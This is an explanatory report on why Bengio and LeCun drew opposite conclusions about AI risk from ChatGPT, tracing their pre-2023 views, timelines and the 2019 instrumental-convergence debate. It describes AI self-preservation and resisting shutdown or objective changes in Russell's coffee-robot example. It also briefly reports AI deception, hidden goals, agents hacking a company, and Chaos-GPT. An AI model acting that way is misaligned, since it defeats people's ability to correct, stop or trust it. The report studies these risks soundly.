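# Why Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun drew different conclusions from ChatGPT

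## Who are Bengio and LeCun, and what did ChatGPT show them?

Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun are computer scientists who did much of the founding work on deep learning, the technique behind nearly all of today's artificial intelligence. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's closest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, with Geoffrey Hinton. In November 2022 OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, and over the following months the two men drew opposite conclusions from it. Bengio, who had thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away, cut his estimate to between 5 and 20 years and began to warn of catastrophe. LeCun continued to call such fears unfounded.

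In ordinary software a programmer writes out each step, whereas a deep learning system learns from examples, as ACM (2019), which gives the Turing Award, explained when it announced the prize. The system is a neural network, made up of layers of simple computing units that loosely resemble brain cells and influence one another through weighted connections. "Deep" refers to the number of layers. A learning algorithm runs examples through the network, such as labelled photographs, and changes the weights until the pixels of a cat lead to the output "cat". The usual algorithm, backpropagation, works out how much each weight contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly. Few researchers put much faith in this approach in the early 2000s, and the three laureates were among those who kept working on it. Much of the field was persuaded after 2012, when a deep network almost halved the error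 rate in ImageNet, a prominent competition in recognising objects in pictures.

### The two men

Bengio, born in Paris in 1964, has spent most of his career in Montreal. According to Yoshua Bengio's website, he took his doctorate at McGill University in 1991, spent a year at MIT and another at AT&T Bell Laboratories in New Jersey, and joined the Université de Montréal in September 1993. His best-known work concerns language. In a 2000 paper, he trained a neural network to predict the next word of a text. As it trained, the network learned an "embedding" for each word, a list of numbers that is similar for words with similar uses. His group later introduced a form of attention, which lets a translation network weight the words of the original by their relevance to each word it produces. In late 2022 he was a professor at the Université de Montréal and scientific director of Mila, the Quebec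 AI institute he had founded. O'Brien (2023) pointed out in *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings* that he was also the only one of the three laureates who had not taken a job with a tech giant. CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* (2026) describes him as the most cited scientist alive. *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix* (Goldman, 2026) describes LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio has run since 2025, which works on AI without hidden goals.

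LeCun, born near Paris in 1960, earned his doctorate there in 1987, worked under Hinton in Toronto and moved to Bell Laboratories in 1988. His main contribution is the convolutional network, which applies the same small pattern detector to every part of an image, so that an edge or a loop learned in one corner can be recognized anywhere. He was the first to train such a network on images of handwritten digits, and banks later used similar systems to read checks. He became a professor at New York University in 2003 and joined Facebook, now Meta, in December 2013, according to his company biography, Facebook AI's *Yann LeCun*. In late 2022 he was Meta's chief AI scientist and a part-time professor at NYU. He has since left Meta and co-founded AMI Labs, which builds world models, internal models that let a system predict how situations develop and what its actions would cause. *A toddler beats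 ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports his reasons for leaving and his view that large language models are a dead end.

Bengio's and LeCun's careers overlap a good deal. In Facebook AI's *Turing Award presented to Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton, and Yoshua Bengio* (2019), LeCun recalled giving a talk at McGill where Bengio, then a master's student, kept asking very good questions about neural networks. LeCun later hired him at Bell Laboratories, where they worked together on the check-reading systems. They wrote a widely read survey of deep learning with Hinton in 2015, and for years they jointly directed a Canadian research programme on learning in machines and brains. LeCun also credited Bengio with pioneering the use of neural networks to model language. Their later disagreement is therefore unlikely to come from one of them simply not understanding how the technology works.

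### How a large language model works

A large language model, or LLM, is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, the network assigns a probability to every token that might follow. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next, so a probability of one half gives a penalty of about 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives about 4.6. Backpropagation then adjusts the weights to make the penalty a little smaller, and the process repeats across the text. Nobody labels anything by hand at this stage, because the correct next token is already in the text.

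Multiplying the predictions together gives the probability of a whole passage of *n* tokens:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

To write, the model picks a token from its predicted probabilities, adds it to the text, and predicts again from the longer text. The model is called autoregressive because each token it produces is conditioned on those before it. Part of LeCun's technical criticism concerns this property.

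Two developments took the idea from Bengio's small network of 2000 to the systems of 2022. The first was the transformer, a network design that relies heavily on attention, which Google researchers published in 2017. It is the "T" in ChatGPT. The second was scaling, which means improving a model by using more computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network, mostly connection weights) without a new design. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-3, released a year later, had 175 billion and much the same architecture, and it could do many tasks from a few examples in the prompt, without further training.

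### What was new in ChatGPT and GPT-4

A model with only this training continues text, so it may follow a question with five more questions instead of an answer, because lists of questions are common on the internet. OpenAI (2022) described how it turned such a model into a conversational one. It started with a GPT-3.5 series model that had finished training in early 2022. Human trainers wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI trained the model to imitate them. Trainers then ranked alternative replies by quality. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second network, a reward model, to predict which replies people prefer, and then adjusted the chatbot so that its replies would score higher. It repeated this process several times. OpenAI had already used this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, to train InstructGPT, an earlier model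 that follows written instructions. It collected the data slightly differently for the chatbot.

So little about how ChatGPT was made could have surprised either man. But it let anyone try the result for free, in a conversation where they could follow up, object and change the subject. AIwire's *OpenAI's New GPT-3.5 Chatbot Can Rhyme like Snoop Dogg* (2022) reported that ChatGPT had more than a million users in less than a week. OpenAI acknowledged that the chatbot sometimes wrote plausible but false answers, and that it could claim not to know something, then answer correctly when the question was slightly reworded. It also usually guessed what an ambiguous request meant when it should have asked. OpenAI thought the false answers would be hard to fix, partly because training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly.

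GPT-4 followed in March 2023. It accepted images as well as text and passed a simulated bar exam that GPT-3.5 had failed. OpenAI did not disclose the model's size or design details, so outsiders could not tell how much of the improvement came from scaling alone. That May, Bengio told the Associated Press that the latest language models already passed the Turing test, "at least on the surface" in O'Brien's wording. Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950 to judge whether a machine's conversation can be distinguished from a person's. A system can hold a humanlike conversation and still lack other human abilities. Much of the dispute between Bengio and LeCun is about how much can be inferred about those abilities from conversation.

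### The terms of the argument

In this report, human-level AI means AI that matches people across the range of mental tasks, and superhuman AI means AI that clearly exceeds them across that range. Many writers use artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean roughly the same thing as human-level AI, but definitions vary. A chess program that plays far better than any person is neither human-level nor superhuman AI, because chess is only one task. A timeline is a person's estimate of when human-level or superhuman AI will exist. It may be a single date, a range, or a probability for each year. Two people can give the same range but disagree widely about how likely the earlier years are.

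An update is a change in how likely someone thinks a claim is, made in response to evidence. Probability theory says how large it should be:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

In an invented example, two researchers each put the odds of human-level AI arriving within twenty years at 1 to 9, or 10%, and then both see a fluent chatbot. One thinks such fluency is six times as likely if human-level AI will arrive by then as if it won't, and so moves to odds of 6 to 9, or 40%. The other thinks fluency is equally likely either way and stays at 10%. Both calculations are correct. Two people who draw different conclusions from ChatGPT may therefore disagree about what fluent text is evidence of, or they may have started from different odds.

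Existential risk is the risk that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses control over its future. The second outcome includes a world in which people survive but no longer decide anything important. Loss of control also has a narrower sense, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. People often use the term more loosely in public. When Bengio said in September 2026 that humanity is "losing control" of AI (RTL Today, *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP*, 2026), he was describing a process already under way, not saying that control has gone for good. LeCun rejects the extreme version outright. At a press event in Seoul the following month, he called an AI takeover science fiction (Park, *Yann LeCun: "AI Rule over Humanity Is Science Fiction"*, 2026, in Korean).

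### Hinton, and the main events

Hinton changed his mind about how well these systems reason, and he left Google in the spring of 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers. TIME reported that year that he and Bengio had separately reached very similar conclusions. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, still counted LeCun that October as the only one of the three who was not deeply concerned.

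Bengio describes his change of mind in an open letter to AI researchers, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), which is also the source for some of the later dates below.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| March 2023 | Bengio speaks out about AI risk and joins a call for a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4 |
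| June 2023 | Bengio and LeCun take opposite sides in the Munk Debate in Toronto, before an audience that votes |
| July 2023 | Bengio testifies before the US Senate |
| June 2025 | LawZero launches |
| December 2025 | LeCun co-founds AMI Labs |
| January 2026 | Bengio tells Goldman that his optimism has risen "by a big margin" |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's agents hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models |
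| July 2026 | LeCun explains his departure from Meta at the RAISE conference, as Dina reports |
| 16 September 2026 | AFP publishes Bengio's "losing control" interview |
| 1 October 2026 | Fortune publishes Forlini's interview with LeCun |
| 8 October 2026 | Bengio publishes his open letter, shortly after briefing the UN Security Council |
| October 2026 | Canada and Germany commit more than $200 million to LawZero's work |
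| 12 October 2026 | LeCun speaks against slowing AI development in Seoul |
| 24 November 2026 | CBS News publishes a new warning from Bengio |

### How soon, how dangerous, and what to do

Bengio's and LeCun's views on AI cover three separate questions: how soon human-level or superhuman AI will exist; how likely it would be to do great harm, and by what route; and what governments, companies and researchers should do about it now. Public accounts tend to merge these questions by describing one man as worried and the other as unworried, even though an answer to one does not settle the others. Someone might expect human-level AI in five years and think it easy to control, or expect it in fifty and think it likely to be fatal.

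In May 2023 Bengio told the Associated Press that his main concern was people exploiting chatbots to destabilise democracies, mount cyberattacks and spread disinformation. People could do all of this with an AI that has no aims of its own. LawZero's research instead addresses systems that develop hidden goals, deceive their users or resist being switched off. Evidence about one of these dangers may be of little use in assessing the other.

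Bengio's views since then show that the answers can change independently. In January 2026 he told Goldman that he had become more optimistic because he now believed that a technical solution existed, even though he said the abilities of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had grown exponentially. His open letter that October shows that people can agree about the danger but disagree about what to do. He wrote that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who run two of the leading AI companies, had given speeches to the Security Council very like his own. Their companies keep building more powerful models, partly on the argument that a rival would otherwise get there first. Bengio rejects that argument and asks their staff to leave.

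LeCun also gave several answers in Seoul. According to Park, he said that present AI is not smart enough to control humanity, that progress will come gradually across many fields, which rules out a sudden takeover, and that with proper safety standards developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft. He opposed a slowdown. The claim about present AI could be true today and false in a few years. The comparison with jets is a claim about engineering, and it is an answer to Bengio only if it also holds for much more capable systems.

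## What did each of them believe before ChatGPT?

LeCun was comparing AI to aircraft by September 2019, when he told the computer scientist Stuart Russell on Facebook that early jetliners had lost wings and early cars had lacked seat belts. He wrote that there would be mistakes with AI too, but that he saw no high risk of building an existential threat by accident. Bengio joined the argument. The thread is the best evidence of what both men thought about dangerous AI before ChatGPT, because they wrote it three years before ChatGPT's release rather than recalling their views afterwards. Some better-known statements about Bengio's old views, including that he had expected human-level AI to take "decades to centuries", come from an essay he wrote in 2023.

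### Does intelligence bring a wish to dominate?

On 26 September 2019 LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador published an opinion piece in Scientific American, *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in our primate ancestors. They defined intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, and argued that it doesn't supply the goal itself. Natural selection gave animals a survival instinct, but AI systems never went through natural selection.

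Zador and LeCun concluded from the behavior of other intelligent animals that the urge to dominate is associated more with testosterone than with intelligence. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance. Female Asian elephants cooperate in close groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight over mates.

They expected armies to use AI as a weapon, cited an estimate that it could displace 47% of US jobs in the long run, and worried about inequality. They even accepted that superintelligent robots might one day fight a third world war, though under human command. But they denied that a machine would try to take over without being told to.

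### Russell's coffee robot

LeCun shared the article on Facebook, and a forum post, *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, reproduces the argument that followed. A commenter, Elliot Olds, objected that LeCun had never addressed the main reason people worry, which is instrumental goals. These are goals that help with almost any other goal, so a capable system has a reason to pursue them whatever its makers asked for. Olds gave the example of an AI whose task is to make as much money as possible on the stock market. Even without any evolved instincts, it would resist a shutdown, because it makes no money while it is off, and it would seek power, because power helps it make more.

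Russell, a professor at Berkeley who wrote one of the most widely used AI textbooks, reduced the point to a toy problem. He used a Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent chooses actions, chance partly decides what follows, and the best strategy is the one with the highest expected reward. A robot earns its only reward by fetching coffee. A human might switch it off first, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. If the coffee is worth 1 and the chance of a shutdown is *p*, the choice looks like this:

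- leave the button alone: expected reward = 1 − *p*
- press the button: expected reward = 1

Pressing is better for any *p* above zero, even one in a million. The robot needs no hatred and no fear of death.

LeCun said he understood the argument but thought it relevant only in a "fantasy world" where people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines and foolish enough to give them objectives without safeguards. He wrote that cars without brakes would kill people, so we put in brakes. The arithmetic supports him in this example. If the designers subtract a penalty *c* for harming the human, pressing the button yields 1 − *c*, and the robot leaves it alone whenever *c* is larger than *p*. Zador similarly objected that attacking people invites retaliation, so pressing the button carries its own risk.

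But somebody has to think of the penalty. Richard Mallah, another participant, said there were too many such caveats to write each into an objective, and that companies had strong reasons to sell AI before it was safe enough. Russell proposed making machines uncertain about what people want, instead of giving them a fixed objective, so that they leave alone whatever they are unsure about.

LeCun also argued that once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no more reason to preserve itself. That is true of errands, but Olds's trading system never finishes its task. He added that a superintelligent machine would be large and need a lot of electricity, so it would be easy to attack physically. If all else failed, he said, people could build a second machine solely to disable the first, and it would win every time given similar computing resources, because specialised machines always beat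 general ones. He offered little support for this last claim. In a part of the thread that appears in Parlons Futur's *The fascinating Facebook debate between Yann LeCun, Stuart Russel and Yoshua Bengio*, he based it on the fact that a virus can kill a far more intelligent person.

Russell and LeCun then argued about Facebook, LeCun's employer. Russell said that companies put wrong objectives into their systems all the time, for instance when social media software maximises clicks. LeCun answered that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and had dropped time spent in the app as a criterion about two years before. Russell thought this proved his point, because Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people for hours a day. LeCun thought it unremarkable that the company had changed the objective after bad side effects appeared.

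LeCun finally said he thought everyone could accept that nobody can foresee all the consequences of an objective, so people must be able to update it and must do so whenever bad effects emerge. He thought the remaining disagreement was over how likely people were to accidentally build a very powerful machine with a bad objective that they could not modify. That was a fair description of the disagreement, but it doesn't answer Russell's argument. A robot with the goal of fetching coffee will fail at that goal if its owner rewrites it, just as it will if its owner switches the robot off, so it has the same reason to prevent both. LeCun needed reasons to think a very capable machine would accept the update. He argued that engineers can edit a machine's objective directly, which they can't do with people, and that they could build equally powerful AI to set the objectives.

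### Bengio as mediator

Bengio had drawn LeCun into the argument by asking how he would answer Russell. Bengio then summarised both sides. He thought the core disagreement was whether people could handle value misalignment, the gap between what a machine's objective rewards and what people want.

Bengio partly agreed with both LeCun and Russell. He agreed with LeCun that designers have much more control over machines than over people, because they choose the machine's objective, and he thought it reasonable to expect a solution eventually. He also agreed that such machines were "not for tomorrow", and said that he and LeCun were both describing something very different from the Terminator stories in the media. But he conceded to Russell that a solution was not certain. He found it hard to completely deny that future systems might surpass human intelligence in ways that would make our attempts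 to give them safe objectives fail. He also liked Russell's idea of a machine that holds back when it is unsure whether an action would hurt someone.

Bengio also made some points of his own. LeCun had suggested that powerful AI systems could set the objectives of other powerful systems, rather like the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, a method from Bengio's laboratory. The network's generator produces fakes, such as images, while its discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Bengio replied that discriminators tend to be biased, and that a generator trained against a fixed one ends up making a single kind of output that happens to pass. An AI overseer might have similar blind spots. He also doubted that societies could keep correcting mistakes as they appeared, because more powerful agents can exploit a badly written rule more easily, each error does more harm, and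 there is less time to react. Finally, he worried that a single person acting stupidly or greedily could release a dangerous AI, even one that was not superintelligent.

Bengio suspected that the two sides also disagreed about acceptable risk. He wrote that perhaps LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not. This was a guess, since neither LeCun nor Zador had given a number. Even if people agreed on the probability, they could still disagree about what to do. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone alive in 2019 amounts to more than seven million expected deaths, before counting future generations.

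### How seriously did Bengio take the danger?

A few years earlier, Bengio had sounded much more like LeCun. Knight (2016), in *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*, asked him whether AI might start improving itself and become hard to control. Bengio answered that machines did improve themselves, but very slowly and in very specialised ways. He called them "dumb" and said that people were grossly overestimating the progress. He worried less about a takeover than about misuse, including bad military uses, manipulative advertising and lost jobs. He was still emphasising misuse around the time of his Turing Award, when a Gulf News profile described his worry about "killer robots" in the wrong hands.

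Bengio read Russell between the 2016 interview and the Facebook thread. In his 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he recalls reviewing a preprint of *Human Compatible*, Russell's 2019 book on keeping control of superhuman AI. He says he understood the argument intellectually but had not taken in what it meant for him and his career. He thought existential risk deserved attention but would matter only in a distant future. In the meantime, he expected AI to do a great deal of good, provided governments regulated against discrimination and banned lethal autonomous weapons. He also expected human-level AI to work quite differently from existing systems, which made it hard to design safety measures for it in advance.

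Bengio wrote this recollection after changing his mind, when he had a reason to see his earlier self as complacent. The 2019 thread supports most of it. He could restate Russell's case better than some of the people arguing about it, and he placed the dangerous machines well in the future. The evidence for his timeline is weaker. When Martin Ford asked him in 2018, for *Architects of Intelligence*, to give his best guess at a date for AGI, Bengio refused: "It's useless to guess a date because we have no clue." He would say only that it wouldn't happen in the next few years. Ford let his interviewees revise their words before publication, so this was a considered answer. "Decades to centuries" may well describe what Bengio felt at the time, but he did not commit to it in that interview.

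### Bengio's missing ingredient

Bengio thought human-level AI was far off because deep learning had become good at fast, intuitive thinking but had barely started on slow, deliberate thinking. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls these System 1 and System 2. Recognising a face is a System 1 task, and working through an unfamiliar problem step by step takes System 2. In December 2019 Bengio gave a keynote on the subject at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, as TechTalks' *System 2 deep learning* (2019) reported. He later said that his research on System 2 began with his group's work on attention.

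Bengio cared about System 2 largely because of how people cope with the unfamiliar. Standard learning methods assume that new cases will resemble the training data, but people can manage without that resemblance. He pointed out to Ford that someone who has never had a car accident can imagine one and work out what to do. *Deep Learning for AI*, the Turing lecture he published with LeCun and Hinton in 2021, uses the example of driving on the moon. Nobody has practised it, but a driver can recombine pieces of what he knows about cars and gravity.

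Bengio wanted networks that could do the same, so he looked for inductive biases, which are assumptions built into a network that make it prefer some kinds of solution over others. He and Anirudh Goyal wrote a long paper about them, *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020). One line of work split a network into modules that it could combine in new ways. Another tried to teach networks causes as well as correlations by training them on situations in which someone had deliberately changed something. He wanted to do all this within deep learning, without going back to the hand-written logical rules of older AI.

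In the 2018 interview he also said that a computer that only reads a lot of text has difficulty getting at the meaning of the words, unless something ties them to images, video or objects in the real world. LeCun would become much better known for saying this.

### LeCun's list of what was missing

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, published five months before ChatGPT, LeCun (2022) asked how a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours when self-driving systems still fall short after enormous amounts of training. He answered that the teenager already has a world model. Babies spend months watching before they can do much, and they learn that objects persist when out of sight, move smoothly and fall when unsupported. A new driver can use this knowledge of physics to predict a skid without having to skid first.

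LeCun named three things that machines still had to learn: to represent and predict the world mainly by observing it, to reason and plan using methods compatible with deep learning, and to do so at several levels of detail. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) illustrated the last with a cook making crêpes. It is easy to predict that the cook will fetch flour, mix the batter and pour it into a pan, but impossible to predict where the cook's hands will be at each millisecond, so a useful model has to ignore details that can't be predicted.

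The paper proposed a machine that plans in a loop:

1. A perception module estimates the present state of the world, *s*₀.
2. An actor module proposes a sequence of actions, *a*₀, *a*₁, and so on.
3. The world model predicts each following state from the state and action before it: *s*ₜ₊₁ = Pred(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ).
4. A cost module scores how undesirable each predicted state is and adds up the scores: *F* = Σ *C*(*s*ₜ).
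5. The actor changes its proposed actions to bring *F* down, and the machine repeats the prediction until it has a good plan.
6. The machine carries out the first action or two, looks at the world again, and starts over.

LeCun called this deliberate process "Mode-2", after Kahneman's System 2. A faster "Mode-1" would react directly to what the machine perceived. It could learn from the plans Mode-2 produced, much as a driver learns with practice to change gears without thinking.

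LeCun called language models' success at capturing knowledge from text astonishing, but he gave two reasons why scaling would not take them to human-level AI. First, a language model can assign a probability to every word in a fixed vocabulary, but no one can list all the ways a video might continue. Second, the models could do only very limited reasoning because they could not search for the best course of action towards a goal. He also thought their common sense was shallow because much of what people know about the world is not written down anywhere.

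LeCun acknowledged gaps in his proposal. He called the configurator, the module that would break a task into subgoals, the "most mysterious" part and did not specify how it would work. He also wrote that training world models was arguably the main obstacle to real progress over the next decades.

### How far apart were they?

Bengio and LeCun had similar views of the technology. In a joint interview about their Turing Award with Communications of the ACM, LeCun said the field needed new paradigms, and Bengio said it was far from human-level AI. In 2021, Bengio and colleagues cited GPT-3 as an example and wrote that scaling would improve existing systems a lot but could not overcome their fundamental deficiencies. These included the amount of data and practice the systems needed, their fragility in new conditions, and their weakness at System 2 tasks.

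Before ChatGPT, LeCun was, if anything, more excited about deep learning than Bengio. Both spoke on a panel in Heidelberg in the autumn of 2022, and Communications of the ACM's *Deep Learning is Human, Through and Through* describes LeCun as the most optimistic panelist. He said that deep learning had recently done things none of them had imagined, and that progress was accelerating. Bengio said he didn't think scaling up current networks would be enough. Neither saw why deep learning couldn't be made to reason.

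Bengio's list was mostly about reasoning, which a chatbot can at least appear to do in text. LeCun's began with learning about the physical world by watching it, which a chatbot trained on text could hardly demonstrate, however well it wrote. A conversation with ChatGPT a few weeks later could therefore be strong evidence against Bengio's reasons for expecting a long wait but hardly any evidence against LeCun's.

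They already disagreed about control, but this had little practical effect while both thought such machines were far off. Bengio remembers being glad that other people studied AI safety while he kept working on System 2. LeCun told him in 2019 that until somebody had the beginnings of a design for autonomous AI, they were "arguing about the sex of angels". LeCun's 2022 paper attempted such a design. In 2019 he had counted on people being able to change a machine's basic drives, but the 2022 design put them in a component that neither learning nor outside intervention could alter, to keep the machine's behaviour from drifting.

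## What changed Bengio's mind in the winter and spring of 2023?

Bengio began by looking for ChatGPT's mistakes. He found unusual questions that made it incoherent, and took this as evidence that it was still far from System 2, the deliberate reasoning he thought deep learning lacked. In his August 2023 essay on how AI researchers confront catastrophic risks, he recalled that within a month or two he was more and more impressed. The best systems had largely mastered language, which he had not expected at all. ChatGPT still made up facts and contradicted itself, but it could usually produce "the appearance of reasoning".

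Bengio's writing from the spring of 2023 suggests that his alarm built up slowly, although TIME reported that he had a "visceral" reaction to ChatGPT. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, posted on 5 April 2023, he explained why he had just signed a letter calling for a pause. He wrote that an "unexpected acceleration" had changed his opinion and that he probably would not have signed a year earlier. But he still worried mostly about what people would do with these systems, particularly political disinformation. He wrote that it would be technically wrong to say GPT-4 would become autonomous and threaten humanity. He also distanced himself from much of the writing on existential risk, partly because more distant risks are more uncertain.

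### Scaling, and an idea of his own

When GPT-4 came out in March, Bengio saw clear progress on System 2. He thought it likely that OpenAI had changed nothing fundamental in the design and had just used more computing power, longer training, and more or better data. This counted against the argument he had made in his own papers that System 2 needed new ingredients. Before the Munk Debate in June, he told The Hub, a Canadian news site, that the recent advances "were not even scientific advances" and came only from more computing and more data.

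That made him more worried, because a company can buy more computers but can't schedule a scientific breakthrough. If buying more computers had been enough to produce abilities he expected to need a breakthrough, his estimate of how long the remaining abilities would take was unreliable too.

In their early 2023 post *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML*, Bengio and Hu argued that further scaling was unlikely to stop language models from making factual errors and behaving unpredictably. They cited the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest that had found many tasks on which larger models do worse. They thought the underlying problem was that a language model uses one network both to store knowledge about the world and to work out answers from it.

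The game of Go shows why these jobs conflict. Its rules fit on a page, so a good model of the game should be small, but playing at champion level takes a very large network because the rules allow so many possible games. A network that large can easily learn an overcomplicated version of the rules from a limited set of examples, and then fail in positions unlike those it has seen.

Bengio and Hu proposed separating the two. A compact world model would hold the knowledge, and a large "inference machine" would learn to answer questions consistently with it. The inference machine could practise on questions put to the world model, so its supply of examples would depend on computing power, not on the amount of real data. Bengio's laboratory was developing a method for this called generative flow networks, or GFlowNets. A GFlowNet builds an answer in small steps, as a chemist might design a molecule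 one atom at a time, and learns to produce a range of good answers instead of just one.

This is probably what Bengio meant when he wrote that he had been working for over two years on an approach that could potentially bridge the System 2 gap. Considering that work alongside GPT-4, he began to think his old estimates needed to change radically. The large networks already existed, and he thought he might have what they lacked.

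### How big was the change in his timeline?

Bengio gave his old and new estimates at least three times that summer: in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, in the *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) to a US Senate subcommittee, and in the August essay.

| 2023 | Old estimate | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| June, FAQ | 20 to 100 years | 5 to 20 years for superhuman AI, with 95% confidence |
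| July, Senate | a few decades to a century | a few years to a couple of decades for human-level AI |
| August, essay | decades to centuries | 5 to 20 years for human-level AI, with 90% confidence |

Bengio's old estimates differ because he was reconstructing them. He had declined to give Martin Ford a date in 2018, so there is no earlier forecast to check them against. His new estimates are more consistent, though he was oddly more confident about superhuman AI than about human-level AI, given the same range for both. He may not have distinguished much between the two, since he expected superhuman AI to follow almost automatically from human-level AI.

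He also sounded less certain in conversation than "90% confidence" implies. He told The Hub that he didn't really know when it would happen, and that work on the problem should start now whether it was three years away or thirty.

Other researchers also came to expect AGI sooner, though not as soon as Bengio did. Lovely, a journalist who writes about AI, reports that in a large 2023 survey of machine learning researchers, the median respondent gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2047, 13 years sooner than in a similar earlier survey. Bengio's range ended in 2043, so he gave AGI at least a 90% chance of arriving before 2047.

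### Did fluent text support such a short timeline?

Bengio had some good reasons in 2023 to take fluency seriously. The models had already reached a milestone that he and many colleagues had thought distant. They were also general, and he told The Hub that they could solve puzzles that seem to require thinking, including ones they had not been trained on. And ChatGPT's success was bringing billions of dollars into research on the weaknesses he had identified.

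But to go from there to an estimate of human-level AI within 20 years, he had to assume that what looked like reasoning was at least partly reasoning. The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird and the cognitive scientist Marco Ragni doubted this. In a 2023 abstract reprinted by Mind Matters (2023), they accepted that chatbots passed the Turing test but denied that they think. They proposed treating a program like a participant in a psychology study by testing what inferences it draws and whether it understands its own way of reasoning, and, if possible, examining its source code.

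Their test is whether a machine reasons as people do, whereas Bengio's worry depends on what it can accomplish. A machine that solves problems in ways people don't could still be dangerous. When his interviewer at The Hub asked whether the models were really thinking, Bengio replied that he didn't know whether the interviewer was thinking either. The stronger objection is that the models were unreliable, as Bengio and Hu had argued themselves, and making them reliable may require much more progress.

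He also had to assume that System 2 was the last major obstacle. In the FAQ, an imaginary sceptic says researchers often think they are about to reach the top of the mountain, only to find another behind it. Bengio answered "Very true", but said there might or might not be another mountain and that it would be unwise to count on one.

His reading of GPT-4 was also partly a guess, because OpenAI had not disclosed how it built the model. According to *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), the AI industry has used the word "scaling" since GPT-3 for increases in parameters, computing power, the amount and quality of data, and later reinforcement learning and time spent reasoning. Someone who credits scaling with an improvement in reasoning may therefore be including important changes in method.

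Bengio's two main reasons for shortening his timeline are also in tension. If GPT-4 had made progress on System 2 without the ingredients he thought necessary, his theory of what was missing had failed a test, which is a reason to doubt its implication that GFlowNets could close the rest of the gap. He could reply that human-level AI might come from either scaling or a new idea, and that having two possible routes makes an early arrival more likely.

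I think the evidence gave him good reason to stop being confident that human-level AI was a long way off, but less reason to be 90% confident that it would arrive in 5 to 20 years.

A bad surprise should usually make a forecaster less certain, but Bengio's range narrowed from 80 years wide to 15. The change looks smaller as a ratio, since the longest wait was five times the shortest before and four times afterwards.

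### Why human-level AI would not stay at human level

Besides shortening his timeline, Bengio came to believe that a machine working on the same principles as human intelligence would automatically surpass people. He credited Geoffrey Hinton with explaining why.

Hinton made the argument in a public lecture in Cambridge on 25 May 2023. His summary, in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), contrasts brains with digital computers. A brain's knowledge depends on the quirks of the individual brain and dies with it. To pass that knowledge on, a teacher has to produce examples for a student to imitate, which is slow. Exactly the same digital network can run on many computers. Each copy can learn from different data, and the copies can then average the changes to their weights, so every copy gains from what the others learned.

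Bengio illustrated the difference with the speed of speech, about 39 bits per second, a figure from a 2019 study described in CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*. Researchers recorded ten speakers in each of 17 languages reading short texts, then multiplied the syllables spoken per second by the average information in each syllable. Languages with faster speech had less information per syllable, so the rates were roughly equal.

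GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, come to 2.8 trillion bits. Reciting them at 39 bits per second would take about 2,300 years. A connection carrying 100 billion bits per second would transfer them in 28 seconds. This comparison exaggerates the advantage, because a bit of a network's weights is less useful than a bit of well-chosen explanation. A teacher can convey a useful idea in one sentence to a student who already knows a lot.

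Fast copying also makes up for slow learning. Bengio told the Senate that a person would need tens of thousands of lifetimes to read as much as ChatGPT had. This also means that ChatGPT needed vastly more text than a child does. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, a post from May 2023, he acknowledged that evolution has given brains useful built-in assumptions that AI still lacks. He also noted that a brain runs on about 12 watts, while a cluster of 10,000 of the chips used to train leading models uses roughly a million. The digital advantage therefore makes it likely that a machine with human learning abilities would overtake people, but it doesn't help much in predicting when anyone will build one.

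### From chatbot to agent

ChatGPT only answered questions as they came, so it had little reason to resist being switched off. Bengio stopped finding this reassuring when he saw how easily people could turn a chatbot into an agent. Auto-GPT, a program released in the spring of 2023, gave a language model a goal, prompted it for the next step, carried out that step on the internet, and repeated the process without a person approving each action. Someone soon made Chaos-GPT, a joke version instructed to destroy humanity.

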